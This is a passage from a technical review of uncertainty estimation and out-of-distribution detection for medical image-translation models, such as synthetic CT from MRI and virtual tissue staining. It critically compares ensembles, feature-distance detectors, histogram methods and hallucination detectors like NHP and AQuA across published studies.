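They call this ratio "scibilic" uncertainty, from the Latin for "knowable", because it should be high where the model could have learned to predict the tissue but lacked the right training data. Suppose the epistemic and aleatoric values are 0.04 and 0.10 in a lesion, and 0.06 and 0.60 in the scalp. The scalp has the higher epistemic uncertainty, but its ratio is only 0.1, compared with 0.4 in the lesion. A cutoff of 0.15, which worked best on the altered scans, would therefore mark only the lesion.

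The ratio fails when an anomaly raises both kinds of uncertainty. If the lesion's aleatoric value were 0.40 instead of 0.10, its ratio would also be 0.1 and the lesion would go unnoticed. The group's noise experiment shows that aleatoric uncertainty can rise on unfamiliar inputs.

The detection rates are probably too high, because Reinhold and colleagues computed them on the same 25 scans they used to find the best cutoff. They also didn't measure how often the method marks something in a healthy scan. A blank cube is easy to detect because it has no noise or texture, so a simple filter for perfectly flat regions would find it. There was no expert outline of the real patient's abnormality to compare with the map.

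Their network also translated somewhat less accurately than the ordinary U-Net. They attribute this partly to dropout, which removes about 20% of the weights in each pass.

### Metal implants

In the stent test by Ou and colleagues, most methods did about equally well. The exception was BayesDiff, which estimates uncertainty only about the weights of the last layer. Its AUROC depended heavily on the choice of score. It was 0.48, no better than chance, when Ou and colleagues averaged the uncertainty maps, and 0.82 when they took the maximum.

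The slices with and without stents came from the same outside hospitals. The AUROC therefore measures how well uncertainty picks out stents among scans that were already somewhat unfamiliar, and it could be higher within a single familiar hospital. In Ou and colleagues' examples, uncertainty was high where the predicted anatomy was wrong, but the highest values were not always on the stent, so a user who looked only at the brightest spot on the uncertainty map could miss the stent that caused the error.

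Hip replacements are a more common problem in radiotherapy. Metal distorts MRI scans and erases part of the signal, and Zala, Lapaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Widening MR-only radiotherapy to patients with hip implants*, note that most studies of CT prediction have excluded patients with implants. They included such patients in training, using 16 patients with hip replacements to train pix2pix models, adding 16 without in one experiment, and testing on four. No one appears to have published how often uncertainty detects a hip implant when the training data contained none.

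### New scanners and hospitals

Radiologists call a predicted CT scan a synthetic CT. *Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy* (2026) describes two main uses: replacing the planning CT with a prediction from MRI, and correcting cone-beam CT. The treatment machine can take cone-beam CT scans every day, but they are not accurate enough for dose calculations. CT values are in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0.

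*Automatic Online Quality Control of Synthetic CTs* (van Harten, Wolterink and colleagues, 2019) reports the clearest success for an ensemble on a new scanner, and one of the earliest. Three CycleGANs were trained to predict CT from brain MRI. Each processed slices cut in a different direction (horizontal, front-to-back or side-to-side), which should make all three less likely to make the same mistake. The uncertainty at each voxel was the largest difference between any two predictions, and the score was the average uncertainty over the head.

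| Test scans | Number | Uncertainty score (HU) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scanner | 20 | 135 ± 8.3 |
| Familiar scanner, with gadolinium | 20 | 144 ± 9.6 |
| Different scanner | 34 | 202 ± 13.7 |

A single threshold separated every scan taken on the different scanner from every familiar one. Scans with gadolinium, a contrast agent that brightens some tissues, were much harder to detect. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.76, and a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would detect about 31% of the gadolinium scans. But missing them may do little harm, because their translation errors also overlapped with those of the familiar scans. Within both groups, scans with higher uncertainty tended to have larger errors.

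The test that gave the perfect result changed several things at once. The familiar scans came from patients in a 1.5-tesla Philips scanner, and the others came from healthy volunteers in a 3-tesla Siemens scanner with different settings. A smaller change, such as a software update, might raise the score far less. The volunteers had no CT scans, so the error in their predicted CT scans is unknown.

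*Modeling dose uncertainty in cone-beam computed tomography* (Hémon, Cubero and colleagues, 2025) also found higher uncertainty on scans from other hospitals. Its model corrects cone-beam scans of the head and neck and combines a variance head with 50 dropout passes. The average uncertainty was significantly higher for three patients from three unseen hospitals than for 26 from the training hospital. However, the outside group was small, and its scans had part of the face removed to protect privacy, which may have raised the uncertainty regardless of any effect of the scanner.

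The maps remained useful on these three patients. The correlation between uncertainty and error across voxels was 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.65 to 0.72 at the training hospital. Hémon and colleagues compared this with earlier results, including 0.64 from van Harten and colleagues, but that figure is the correlation between the average uncertainty and average error of whole scans. A correlation across voxels can be high in every patient just because some tissue boundaries are always hard to predict, even if the uncertainty is no guide to which patient has the worst scan. *A digital-twin framework for forecasting treatment-day imaging with contour uncertainty* (2026) cites a systematic review of uncertainty in radiotherapy that found no standard for reporting it.

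An error in HU matters to a patient only if it changes the radiation dose. Hémon and colleagues generated 50 plausible CT scans for each of six patients from the training hospital and recalculated the dose on each scan. They drew an interval of three standard deviations around the predicted dose. The dose calculated from the real CT scan stayed within this interval for five patients but fell outside it in high-dose regions for the sixth. They did not run this test on the three patients from outside that hospital, for whom it would have been most informative.

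### When error rises and spread does not

Boussot, Hémon and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *TotalSynth*. They trained an ensemble of five networks to predict CT from MRI in many parts of the body, and measured the variance of the predictions across the five networks and mirrored copies of the input. On the main test set, the average error was 67 HU and the average variance was 1,822 HU². On whole-body scans of healthy volunteers from an outside dataset, the error rose to 101 HU but the variance fell to 1,546 HU², so a threshold on the average variance would have given no warning.

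Differences in anatomy may account for part of this. In the main test set, the variance averaged 3,402 HU² for brain scans and only 752 HU² for chest scans, so a scan that covers most of the body could have a low average even if every region were more uncertain than usual. Comparing the same regions in both datasets would settle the question. Variance also tracked error poorly across the six groups in the main test set. The correlation between average error and average variance was only about 0.14, and pelvic scans had the smallest errors but the second-highest variance.

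Each volunteer's scan came in two versions, in-phase and out-of-phase, which the scanner computes from the same measurements. Both show the same body in the same position and differ only in contrast, so anatomy can't explain why the variance was 917 HU² for the in-phase version and 2,133 HU² for the out-of-phase one. The in-phase images had about half the variance of the main test set, although their errors were larger.

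Boussot and colleagues then continued training on 45 of the volunteers. On the other 15, the error fell by 38%, to 62 HU, while the variance fell by 80%, to 303 HU². A variance threshold chosen before such an adaptation would be far too high afterwards.

The spread also depends on how the training pairs were prepared. Patients move between scans, so software has to warp the CT scan to fit the MRI scan, and some misalignment always remains. Boussot, Hémon and colleagues (2026), in *When Misalignment Becomes Supervision*, trained the same kind of ensemble on pairs aligned by two different programs. The program with the less consistent alignment gave a higher variance on every set of test scans, but by very different amounts:

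| MRI test scans | Increase in variance |
|---|---|
| Abdomen, head and neck, chest (in training data) | 30% |
| Brain (not in training data) | 3% |
| Pelvis (not in training data) | 116% |
| Outside dataset with an unfamiliar type of MRI | 62% |

Poorer alignment therefore increased the ratio of variance on pelvic scans to variance on familiar scans by about 67%, and reduced the ratio for brain scans by about 21%. This would make pelvic scans easier to detect as unfamiliar and brain scans harder. Boussot and colleagues argue that uncertainty from misalignment is neither aleatoric nor epistemic, since it comes from how the dataset was built.

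### Checking calibration without matching targets

All these comparisons with error need a real target scan. In *Trustworthy image-to-image translation*, Bench, Ahmed and Thomas (2025) translated mammograms between the styles of three collections, one of scanned film and two of digital images, to produce more varied training data for cancer detection. They had no real target scans because no breast had been X-rayed in both the original and the target style.

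As a substitute for error, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A network trained on everyday photographs turns every image into a list of features. If the features have means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and covariances $C_1$ and $C_2$ in the two sets, then

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

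A lower FID means that the sets are more alike. The FID is reliable only for large sets, so it can't be used to rate a single mammogram or a small group with similar uncertainty. Bench and colleagues therefore degraded the whole test set of 3,500 image patches with increasing amounts of noise. They first checked that the FID rose with the noise, which suggests that it reflects translation quality. They then checked whether the average spread rose with the FID.

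For a CycleGAN with dropout, average spread and FID rose together across the noisy test sets, but the clean images were an exception. When the model translated film into one of the digital styles, clean patches had a higher average spread than some noisy ones despite having a better FID. Bench and colleagues suspect that the model adds false structures to sparse, nearly uniform areas and that noise prevents this by filling those areas in. In one example, the spread was high where the model had added a well-defined semicircle that was not in the original.

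The same effect was stronger in a CycleGAN trained to turn photographs of shoes into sketches. Adding 5% noise greatly improved the sketches. The spread was high on the clean photographs, so it worked well here as a warning of bad output, but it would have failed as a detector of unfamiliar input because the model was trained to translate those photographs.

Bench and colleagues also trained five copies of SynDiff, a diffusion model for unpaired translation. The spread of their outputs also rose with the FID but, unlike the CycleGAN's, didn't level off at high noise. SynDiff tends to shift its output by a few pixels, so they had to realign the five images before measuring the spread to avoid counting these harmless shifts as disagreement.

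The method can show that spread responds to noise, but not that it identifies bad translations. If every patch had a spread of 10 without noise and 20 with heavy noise, the average would follow the FID perfectly, but the spread would not distinguish good patches from bad ones at the same noise level. The FID is also a poor measure for mammograms, because its features are learned from everyday photographs. Bench and colleagues acknowledge these two limits, as well as the small number of noise levels. With three collections available, they could have given each model images from the collection it was not trained on, to test the spread on a real change of scanner and patients.

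## Detection methods that do not use the spread of predictions

Ensemble spread requires training several models and running each one on every image. Many other OOD detectors need only one model, or none, because they score the input or the network's features. Hong and colleagues argue that OOD detection and uncertainty estimation are separate tasks, since uncertainty can also be high on a familiar image that is hard to predict. Measuring unfamiliarity directly avoids this problem, but the score may be only weakly related to errors in the translation.

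### Class probabilities and energy

Researchers designed most of these detectors for classifiers, and some of them can't work without class outputs. A classifier computes a number $\ell_c$, called a logit, for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The oldest detector treats a low top probability as a sign of unfamiliarity. The energy score uses the overall size of the logits instead:

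$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x)=1-\max_c\frac{e^{\ell_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j(x)}},\qquad s_{\text{energy}}(x)=-\log\sum_c e^{\ell_c(x)}$$

The energy score can flag an image that the softmax score misses. For example, logits of 5, 1 and 0 give a top softmax probability of 0.976 and an energy of −5.0. Subtracting 3 from each logit leaves the probability unchanged but raises the energy to −2.0.

The softmax and energy scores require logits, which a translation model does not have, so neither can be used here. This matters little for medical images, where both scores performed poorly even on classifiers. *OpenMIBOOD* compared 24 detectors on classifiers for tumor tissue, surgical video and brain MRI. On the harder unfamiliar images, the softmax score had an average AUROC of 0.53 and the energy score 0.49, about the same as guessing. One classifier's average probability for the label "grasper" was 79%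 on familiar surgical images and 94% on images from robotic surgery, which used different instruments.

*CORE* (2026) attributes such failures to the logits, which depend only on the part of the network's features that helps separate the known classes, so any sign of unfamiliarity in the rest is lost.

### Distance in feature space

Translation networks do have internal features, and a detector can measure how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images. Let $\phi(x)$ be the feature vector of an image at some layer, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of these vectors over the training set. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

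$$d^2(x)=(\phi(x)-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu)$$

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for which combinations of features are typical. Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second is larger because the two features usually rise and fall together, but at (2, −2) one is high and the other is low.

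For classifiers, detectors that measure distance to a mean usually compute one mean per class and take the distance to the nearest. A translation model would need a single mean, which fits poorly if the training tiles form several clusters, such as tumor, fat and muscle. Nearest-neighbor detectors avoid this problem by measuring the distance to the $k$-th closest training image.

The table gives AUROCs from *OpenMIBOOD*. The first column of results is for tumor tissue from a new scanner. The second is the average over the three benchmarks for larger changes, such as new diseases or instruments, often combined with a change of equipment.

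| Detector | New scanner | Larger changes | Possible without classes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.99 | 0.96 | Yes, with one mean |
| ViM (residual plus energy) | 0.60 | 0.81 | No |
| Residual | 0.60 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Mahalanobis, last feature layer | 0.59 | 0.79 | Yes, with one mean |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.58 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Softmax probability | 0.53 | 0.53 | No |
| Energy | 0.54 | 0.49 | No |

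The residual detector measures how much of a feature vector lies in directions along which the training data hardly varies. It nearly matched ViM, so a translation model could still use the most useful part of ViM.

The multi-layer detector's top result is less impressive than it appears because the detector learned its layer weights from a validation set that included the same kinds of unfamiliar images as the test set. It also seems to have relied heavily on changes in appearance. It separated unfamiliar tissue from familiar tissue almost perfectly when the cell type, species, scanner and institution were all new, but did much worse when only the cell type was new. In a virtual staining laboratory, such a detector would probably be better at detecting images from a new scanner than images of a new disease.

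Detection depends heavily on the choice of layer. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) fitted the layer weights with different sets of unfamiliar images. Early layers received more weight for tumor tissue, middle layers for surgical video and late layers for everyday photographs. Weights tuned on one kind of shift may therefore fail on another.

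PRISM needs no unfamiliar examples. It averages each layer's features over all positions, scales the result to length one and joins the layers into a single vector. Principal component analysis then splits this vector into a part $u$ along the main directions of variation in the training data and a remainder $r$. The unfamiliarity score is the squared Mahalanobis distance of $u$ multiplied by $\lVert r\rVert^2$. In the paper that proposed it, PRISM had the best average AUROC across natural, medical and industrial images, using the same settings for all of them. However, because the score is a product, a small distance can cancel out a large remainder. An image with ten times the usual remainder and a tenth of the usual distance gets the usual score.

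A detector that works on a U-Net may not work on a translation model built from transformers. *CORE* found that, of the detector types it compared, feature-based ones had the largest performance gap between convolutional networks and transformers. *SABRE* (2026) questions more generally whether a detector's benchmark results will hold in deployment.

Detection results vary between tissues in ways that are hard to predict. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026) reports best whole-slide AUROCs of almost 1.00 for slides with antibody stains and 0.94 for one set of uterine cancer slides. For the uterine slides, the false-positive rate was still 38% at the usual 95% true-positive rate. One set of breast cancer slides was slightly easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.95, although the benchmark classes breast cancer as the milder shift.

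### Likelihood of the input

A generative model can estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution. One type, the normalizing flow, is an invertible network $g$ that turns images into vectors with a simple known density $p_z$. The log-likelihood of an image is then

$$\log p(x)=\log p_z\big(g(x)\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial g(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

Training a normalizing flow, which estimates how likely an image is, requires only input images, so a laboratory could add one to any translation model. However, flows can assign higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution images than to familiar ones. In one well-known case, generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images.

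A density model can assign higher likelihood to foreign images than to familiar ones even when its density is exactly right. Suppose the 65,536 pixels of a familiar grayscale tile behave like independent normal values with mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is $-\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2$, which for familiar tiles is about −32,768, with a standard deviation of 181. If foreign tiles have slightly lower contrast, with a standard deviation of 0.9 per pixel, their log-likelihood is about −26,500, higher than that of practically any familiar tile. A uniformly gray image with every pixel at the mean has the highest likelihood, although it would never occur in the training data.

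A model could assign an unusually high likelihood to a faded or blurred slide, so flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones would help. An unfamiliar image could still get an ordinary likelihood by chance and go undetected.

Another remedy is to model the network's features instead of the pixels. The detector in *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) fits a normalizing flow to features from all five stages of a classifier. Its AUROC on MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, was 0.94, compared with 0.88 for ViM and 0.86 for the softmax score. The softmax score did far better here than in *OpenMIBOOD*, so these figures depend heavily on the benchmark.

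### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder trained on familiar images should reconstruct them well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as an OOD score. However, the autoencoder is not trained to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly. A flexible network may learn to copy almost anything, and a nearly blank image is easy to reconstruct even if it is unfamiliar. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (Frolova, Vasiliuk et al., 2022) left this approach out of its comparison because it had produced mediocre results in a public challenge on unfamiliar medical scans.

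CycleGAN provides a reconstruction of the input without extra training, because its second generator translates the output back. In the virtual staining tests of Oh and colleagues, the round-trip error barely predicted which tiles were badly translated. Its average HRP across four CycleGAN tasks was only 3.3%, where 0% corresponds to random rejection and 100% to a perfect detector. The liver study by Siddiqui and colleagues also gave reason to doubt round-trip error as a proxy for translation error.

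### Intensity histograms

The simplest detector in this group uses no neural network. Frolova and colleagues resample each CT or MRI scan to a common voxel size, rescale its brightness and count how many voxels fall into each of 150 brightness bins. The OOD score is the Mahalanobis distance between the resulting histogram and those of the training scans.

Across eleven comparisons, the histogram method had an average AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.703 for an ensemble of three segmentation networks and 0.487 for Monte Carlo dropout. On chest CT scans from different scanners but with the same type of lesion, the histogram method scored 0.994 and the ensemble scored 0.547.

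The comparison put the ensemble at some disadvantage because its score averaged the spread over the whole scan, and most voxels were easy background for the CT networks, which were segmenting small lung nodules. Translation networks have to predict every voxel, so an ensemble of them has more opportunity to disagree. Still, the histogram's lead is large enough that any study of ensemble spread on scans should include the histogram as a baseline. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that medical images vary less in viewpoint and lighting than everyday photographs do, which may make simple methods sufficient for some tasks.

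The near-perfect result may come partly from how the datasets were prepared. Each unfamiliar set came from a different collection, and Frolova and colleagues acknowledge that scanner settings could differ along with the disease. They also altered familiar scans with one of six types of corruption, including shuffling the voxels within a region, which leaves a histogram unchanged. If a sixth of the scans had been shuffled, the AUROC could hardly exceed 0.92, so the reported value of at least 0.995 is surprisingly high. Perhaps resampling after the shuffling blended neighboring voxels.

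A histogram also ignores where in the scan each brightness value occurs, so it is unlikely to detect a small artifact or a misplaced organ. The 150-bin version needs more than 150 training scans, because otherwise the covariance matrix can't be inverted.

For H&E-stained tissue, a detector could use a histogram of each color channel in a tile. It should detect a stronger stain or a new scanner, but it would probably also reject many slides the model can handle. In tests by Frolova and colleagues, a histogram-based detector perfectly separated out brain scans from another hospital, although the overlap between predicted and true tumor outlines fell only from 0.907 to 0.878 on those scans.

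### AQuA and repeated round trips

Detectors built for virtual staining are designed to flag bad outputs rather than unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe one called AQuA in *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology*. The virtual staining model predicts an H&E image from autofluorescence, the faint light that unstained tissue gives off when illuminated. A second model predicts autofluorescence from H&E. AQuA translates back and forth five times, so that small errors accumulate, and passes the sequence of images to a classifier. Several output branches of the classifier then vote on whether the virtual stain is acceptable.

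AQuA's accuracy was 99.8% on about 2,100 kidney images and 97.8% on about 2,400 lung images. Once trained, it does not need the true stain, but it takes about ten generator passes per image, comparable to running a ten-member ensemble.

The accuracy figures apply to an easier problem than the one a laboratory faces, which is finding the occasional bad tile from one good model. Huang and colleagues took their bad images from copies of the staining model whose training they had stopped early, and their good images from fully trained copies. A classifier could therefore succeed by recognizing a texture that an undertrained model may leave in every image. In a separate test, the average score of two images was enough to separate five good lung models from five bad ones, which suggests that such model-wide differences were strong.

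Huang and colleagues also tested AQuA on images from a model that had overfitted a small training set, a kind of failure absent from the classifier's training. AQuA classified all of these images as bad. This is encouraging, but overfitting is a failure of the whole model.

Three pathologists accepted some of the images from undertrained models that AQuA rejected, including kidney images with missing nuclei. The pathologists were rating how good the stain looked from the virtual image alone, so they could not tell that a nucleus was missing. This weakens Huang and colleagues' claim that AQuA's performance is superhuman. The one image that the pathologists rejected and AQuA accepted is more relevant to OOD detection because it was a lung image made up almost entirely of red blood cells, which were rare in the training data.

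*HalluGen* (2025) describes a hallucination detector for image restoration that was trained on artificial examples and performed worse on real failures. On new artificial cases, its AUROC was 0.91 for hallucinations that contradicted the measured input and 0.77 for those consistent with it. On the outputs of real restoration models, its AUROC was 0.73.

### The discriminator as a confidence check

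A GAN's discriminator normally has no use after training. Ounissi, Sarbout and colleagues (2025) keep it as a quality check for a model that predicts eight stains in tissue from patients with Crohn's disease (*Scalable, trustworthy generative model for virtual multi-staining from H&E whole slide images*). For each tile, the discriminator produces two maps of how authentic the image appears, one based on brightness and one on color. The confidence map takes the lower of the two values at each pixel.

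Ounissi and colleagues apply this check to the H&E input and again to the virtual stain. For the input, the score is the standard deviation of the confidence map. After examining 47,984 tiles from 2,022 real H&E slides, they set the acceptable range at 3.11% to 14.86%. Tiles outside this range were mostly background or artifacts. In example images, the maps also highlighted contamination, droplets and incorrect staining. They report no detection or false-alarm rate for either check, so it is unclear how many faults the checks would catch.

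There is a theoretical reason for doubt. If real images have density $p_{\text{real}}$ and generated ones $p_{\text{gen}}$, the discriminator that minimizes the standard loss is

$$D^*(y)=\frac{p_{\text{real}}(y)}{p_{\text{real}}(y)+p_{\text{gen}}(y)}$$

If the generator imitates real images perfectly, the optimal discriminator $D^*$ outputs 0.5 everywhere and gives no information. For an image unlike any real or generated image, both densities are close to zero, and training hardly constrains the discriminator's output. The output check also gives the discriminator only the virtual stain, without the H&E input to compare it with, so a realistic stain in the wrong place can pass.

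### How Neural Hallucination Precursor works

Oh and colleagues propose a feature-distance detector called Neural Hallucination Precursor (NHP). It differs from ordinary OOD detectors mainly in comparing a new tile only with tiles the model has translated well.

NHP starts with a calibration set of input tiles and true targets, which can come from the training data. The staining model translates every input, and NHP compares the results with the targets using similarity measures such as SSIM and LPIPS. It keeps only the tiles that are outside the worst fraction $q$ on every measure. With $q=0.75$ and three measures, NHP would keep 1,000 of 4,000 tiles if the measures fully agreed, but only about 60 if they were independent.

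For each remaining tile, NHP takes the features at one layer $l$ of the generator and averages them over all positions. These vectors form the feature bank. A new tile $x$ with feature vector $z(x)$ gets the confidence score

$$f(x)=-\,r_k(x)\,\lVert z(x)\rVert_2^{\gamma}$$

Here $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest vector in the bank after scaling all vectors to length one, so it depends only on their directions. The feature norm, $\lVert z(x)\rVert_2$, adds back the length of $z(x)$, and $\gamma$ controls its influence.

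The choice of $\gamma$ can reverse the ranking of two tiles. Suppose tile A has a neighbor distance of 0.2 and a norm of 10, and tile B has a distance of 0.3 and a norm of 8. With $\gamma=-1$, their scores are −0.020 and −0.038, so B is more suspicious. With $\gamma=2$, their scores are −20 and −19.2, so A is slightly more suspicious.

Classifiers often produce larger feature norms on familiar images, but there is no equivalent rule for translation models. NHP therefore sets $\gamma$, along with $l$, $q$ and $k$, by testing 4,920 combinations and keeping the one with the highest HRP on calibration tiles held out of the bank. The selected combination usually used the generator's second-to-last layer and the heaviest pruning, but $k$ and $\gamma$ varied widely, even for the same task. Fixing $\gamma$ at −1 for all tasks reduced the average HRP from 52.4% to 48.6%.

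Scoring a tile takes one pass through the generator and a search of the bank, which typically adds less than a millisecond. In most tasks, 100 to 200 calibration tiles (counted before pruning) were enough for good performance, but the smallest dataset, of prostate tissue, needed about 1,000.

NHP's need for true targets is a more serious limitation. The targets need not match perfectly, since NHP also worked with stains on neighboring slices. But the mouse liver study had neither matched nor neighboring slices, so NHP could not have pruned its bank or tuned its settings there. NHP also averages the features over the whole tile, so a small crystal may barely change the score.

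### NHP compared with ensembles

Oh and colleagues tested NHP on seven staining tasks in prostate, kidney and breast cancer. Some tasks were to predict H&E from unstained tissue, and others were to predict immune-cell or tumor markers from a simpler stain. They trained 140 models, using two GAN designs for each task and ten random seeds per design. The HRP values below are averages over three measures of similarity to the true stain: SSIM, LPIPS and the peak signal-to-noise ratio.

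| Detector | Basis of the score | Average HRP |
|---|---|---|
| NHP | Distance to well-translated tiles, feature norm | 52.4% |
| NHP without pruning | Distance to all calibration tiles, feature norm | 40.1% |
| Ensemble of ten | Similarity between members' outputs | 42.4% |
| Ensemble of four | Similarity between members' outputs | 13.3% |
| Discriminator | Realism of the output | −0.7% |
| Round trip, pixels (CycleGAN only) | Difference between original and restored input | 3.3% |
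| Round trip, features (CycleGAN only) | Same difference in discriminator features | −3.8% |

The detectors based on GAN components did no better than random rejection on average. They are simple versions of the ideas behind AQuA and the discriminator check, without AQuA's trained classifier or the two-part maps of Ounissi and colleagues. Their failure is a reason to doubt the published checks, but those checks still need to be tested directly.

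NHP's advantage over the ten-member ensemble depends on its access to true stains. Without pruning, it scored slightly below the ensemble, even though its other settings were still tuned on true stains and the ensemble used none. The comparison also comes from NHP's developers, who tuned their method for the measure they reported. A laboratory with matched stains could use them to improve an ensemble's score too, for example by choosing the measure of disagreement that best predicts the error.

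Oh and colleagues computed the ensemble score as the average similarity between pairs of members' outputs, using the same three measures that defined a good translation. The cell and liver studies used pixel variance instead, which might have done better or worse here.

The ten-member ensemble led in one of the 14 combinations of task and design, which predicts H&E from unstained prostate tissue. Its HRP there was 47.5%, compared with 37.2% for NHP. For one of the kidney models that predict the immune-cell marker CD3, the two were tied at about 51%.

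The ranking also changed with the measure of translation quality. Oh and colleagues repeated the prostate test with features from two networks trained on H&E images, which should reflect tissue structure better than LPIPS. The ten-member ensemble averaged 35.2%, the four-member ensemble 34.3% and NHP 33.4%. The ensembles' lead came almost entirely from one combination of design and network, so the result is closer to a tie. For the kidney tasks, NHP led overall on a measure of brightness within the correct cells, by 43.7% to 32.9%. The ensemble led on one of the CD3 models, by 46.4% to 36.9%.

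The number of ensemble members alone can't explain the puzzling four-member result in the main comparison. On the same prostate models, small ensembles averaged only about 3% with the three standard similarity measures but did almost as well as large ones with the tissue-based measures. The result may have more to do with how the standard measures were combined into one score, so the 13.3% average is weak evidence that four members are too few.

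Oh and colleagues suggest that ensembles miss some errors because their members make the same mistake. NHP can still detect such an error if the tile's features differ from those of well-translated tiles.

A pathologist also compared tiles from the most and least confident tenths of NHP's scores, without knowing which was which. In 22 trials, he agreed with NHP nine more times than he disagreed. That is only moderate agreement, given that the tiles came from the two extremes.

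Among the 20 staining models for each task, those with higher average image quality often had a lower HRP, meaning they were harder to monitor. Oh and colleagues suspect that a stronger model compresses its features into a narrower range, which leaves less distance between good and bad tiles. Another possibility is that a good model's remaining errors come mostly from information missing from the input, which makes them harder to predict for any particular tile.

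## Unfamiliar inputs versus wrong outputs

Ensemble spread could be used to detect inputs unlike the training data or to detect wrong outputs. These tasks are different, because a model can translate an unfamiliar image well or a familiar one badly, but many studies treat them as one.

### Four cases

| Input | Output | Example | OOD alarm should | Error alarm should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | Stromal cells with an accurate CD105 prediction | Stay off | Stay off |
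| Familiar | Wrong | Ordinary cells with DNA-damage spots predicted in the wrong places | Stay off | Go off |
| Unfamiliar | Right | Cells given a toxic dose, translated well by a network trained only on non-toxic wells | Go off | Stay off |
| Unfamiliar | Wrong | Prostate cancer cells that should show no CD105 but do in the prediction | Go off | Go off |

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the second task out-of-model-scope detection. If $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer for input $x$, the scope of a model $f$ is the set of inputs that it gets right:

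$$\mathcal D_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

An ideal OOD detector depends only on the task and the training data, while an ideal error detector also depends on the model, so it changes whenever someone retrains the model.

A translated image never matches its target exactly, so someone has to choose a measure of quality and a cutoff. That choice strongly affects which outputs count as wrong. Oh and colleagues found a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of only 0.4 to 0.5 between their three standard similarity measures, so two measures agree on which of two tiles is worse about 70% to 75% of the time. A flawed target can also make a good tile count as bad, because similarity drops when the real stained slide has an artifact that the virtual stain correctly lacks.

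The cell study by Imboden and colleagues mixes detecting unfamiliar inputs with detecting wrong outputs. They describe a false positive as an accurate prediction with high uncertainty, and a false negative as an inaccurate prediction with low uncertainty. But their AUROC counts every pixel inside the boxes as a positive, and the boxes mark unfamiliar content. If the model correctly leaves a prostate cancer cell blank with low uncertainty, the cell counts as a miss. A real error on an ordinary stromal cell counts as a false alarm if its uncertainty is high.

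### Good translations of unfamiliar inputs

Oh and colleagues argue that OOD status is "neither necessary nor sufficient for hallucination". To show that it is not sufficient, they corrupted the inputs of a pix2pixHD model that predicts H&E from stimulated Raman images, which map chemical bonds in unstained tissue. The outputs became only marginally less similar to the real stain, and few tiles failed. A detector that rejected every corrupted tile would have discarded mostly good translations.

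They argue that an input need not be OOD for its translation to be wrong, because some causes of error also affect familiar images. The input may be noisy or lack the required information, and the training data may fit many different models equally well. When they halved the number of spectral bands in the Raman images, stopped training early or replaced pix2pixHD with CycleGAN, the translations got worse, although the tissue was no less familiar.

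The evidence from corrupted inputs depends on how severely researchers choose to corrupt them. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier of small photographs. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the original test images, 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. If half of the images were originals and half had a brightness factor of two, a perfect OOD detector would reject every brightened image and catch 76% of the errors, but 80% of the predictions it rejected would be correct. With a factor of four, it would catch 91% of the errors, and 38% of the rejected predictions would be correct.

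Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect OOD detector on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, using two classifiers for each set. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered or adversarial versions of familiar ones. Among six real detectors, the best at finding unfamiliar images was not always the best at finding errors.

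OOD detection is probably an even worse proxy for error detection in translation than in classification. A classifier is always wrong about a class for which it has no label. Oh and colleagues point out that a translation model can still be right about unfamiliar inputs, citing Tonks and colleagues' drug-screening results on new cell types. For a new cell type without CD105, the correct output is a dark image, which any CD105 model can produce.

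Unfamiliarity can be a strong risk factor for bad translations without being necessary or sufficient for them. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 tiles are unfamiliar, and that half of those have bad translations, compared with 2% of the familiar ones. An unfamiliar tile is then 25 times as likely to have a bad translation. But there are 198 bad translations among the familiar tiles and only 50 among the unfamiliar ones, so a perfect OOD detector would catch only about 20% of the bad translations.

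### The case for flagging unfamiliar inputs anyway

A hospital may want a warning about an unfamiliar input even if the model translates it correctly, because nobody can confirm that the output is right without the real stain. The accuracy figures that justify trusting the model come from a particular kind of test image, and there is no reason to assume they hold for other kinds.

Guidance on medical AI tends to follow this reasoning. *RAISE* (2023), on AI safety in radiology, recommends checking that each scan has the right modality, body part and acquisition settings, because otherwise the performance measured before deployment is not guaranteed. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says developers should consider inputs from outside the application domain and justify any decision not to detect them. The US Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding draft guidance,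 *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is meant to help keep devices safe and effective for their intended use. It recommends, as quoted by MedTech Dive, that validation data represent the intended patients.
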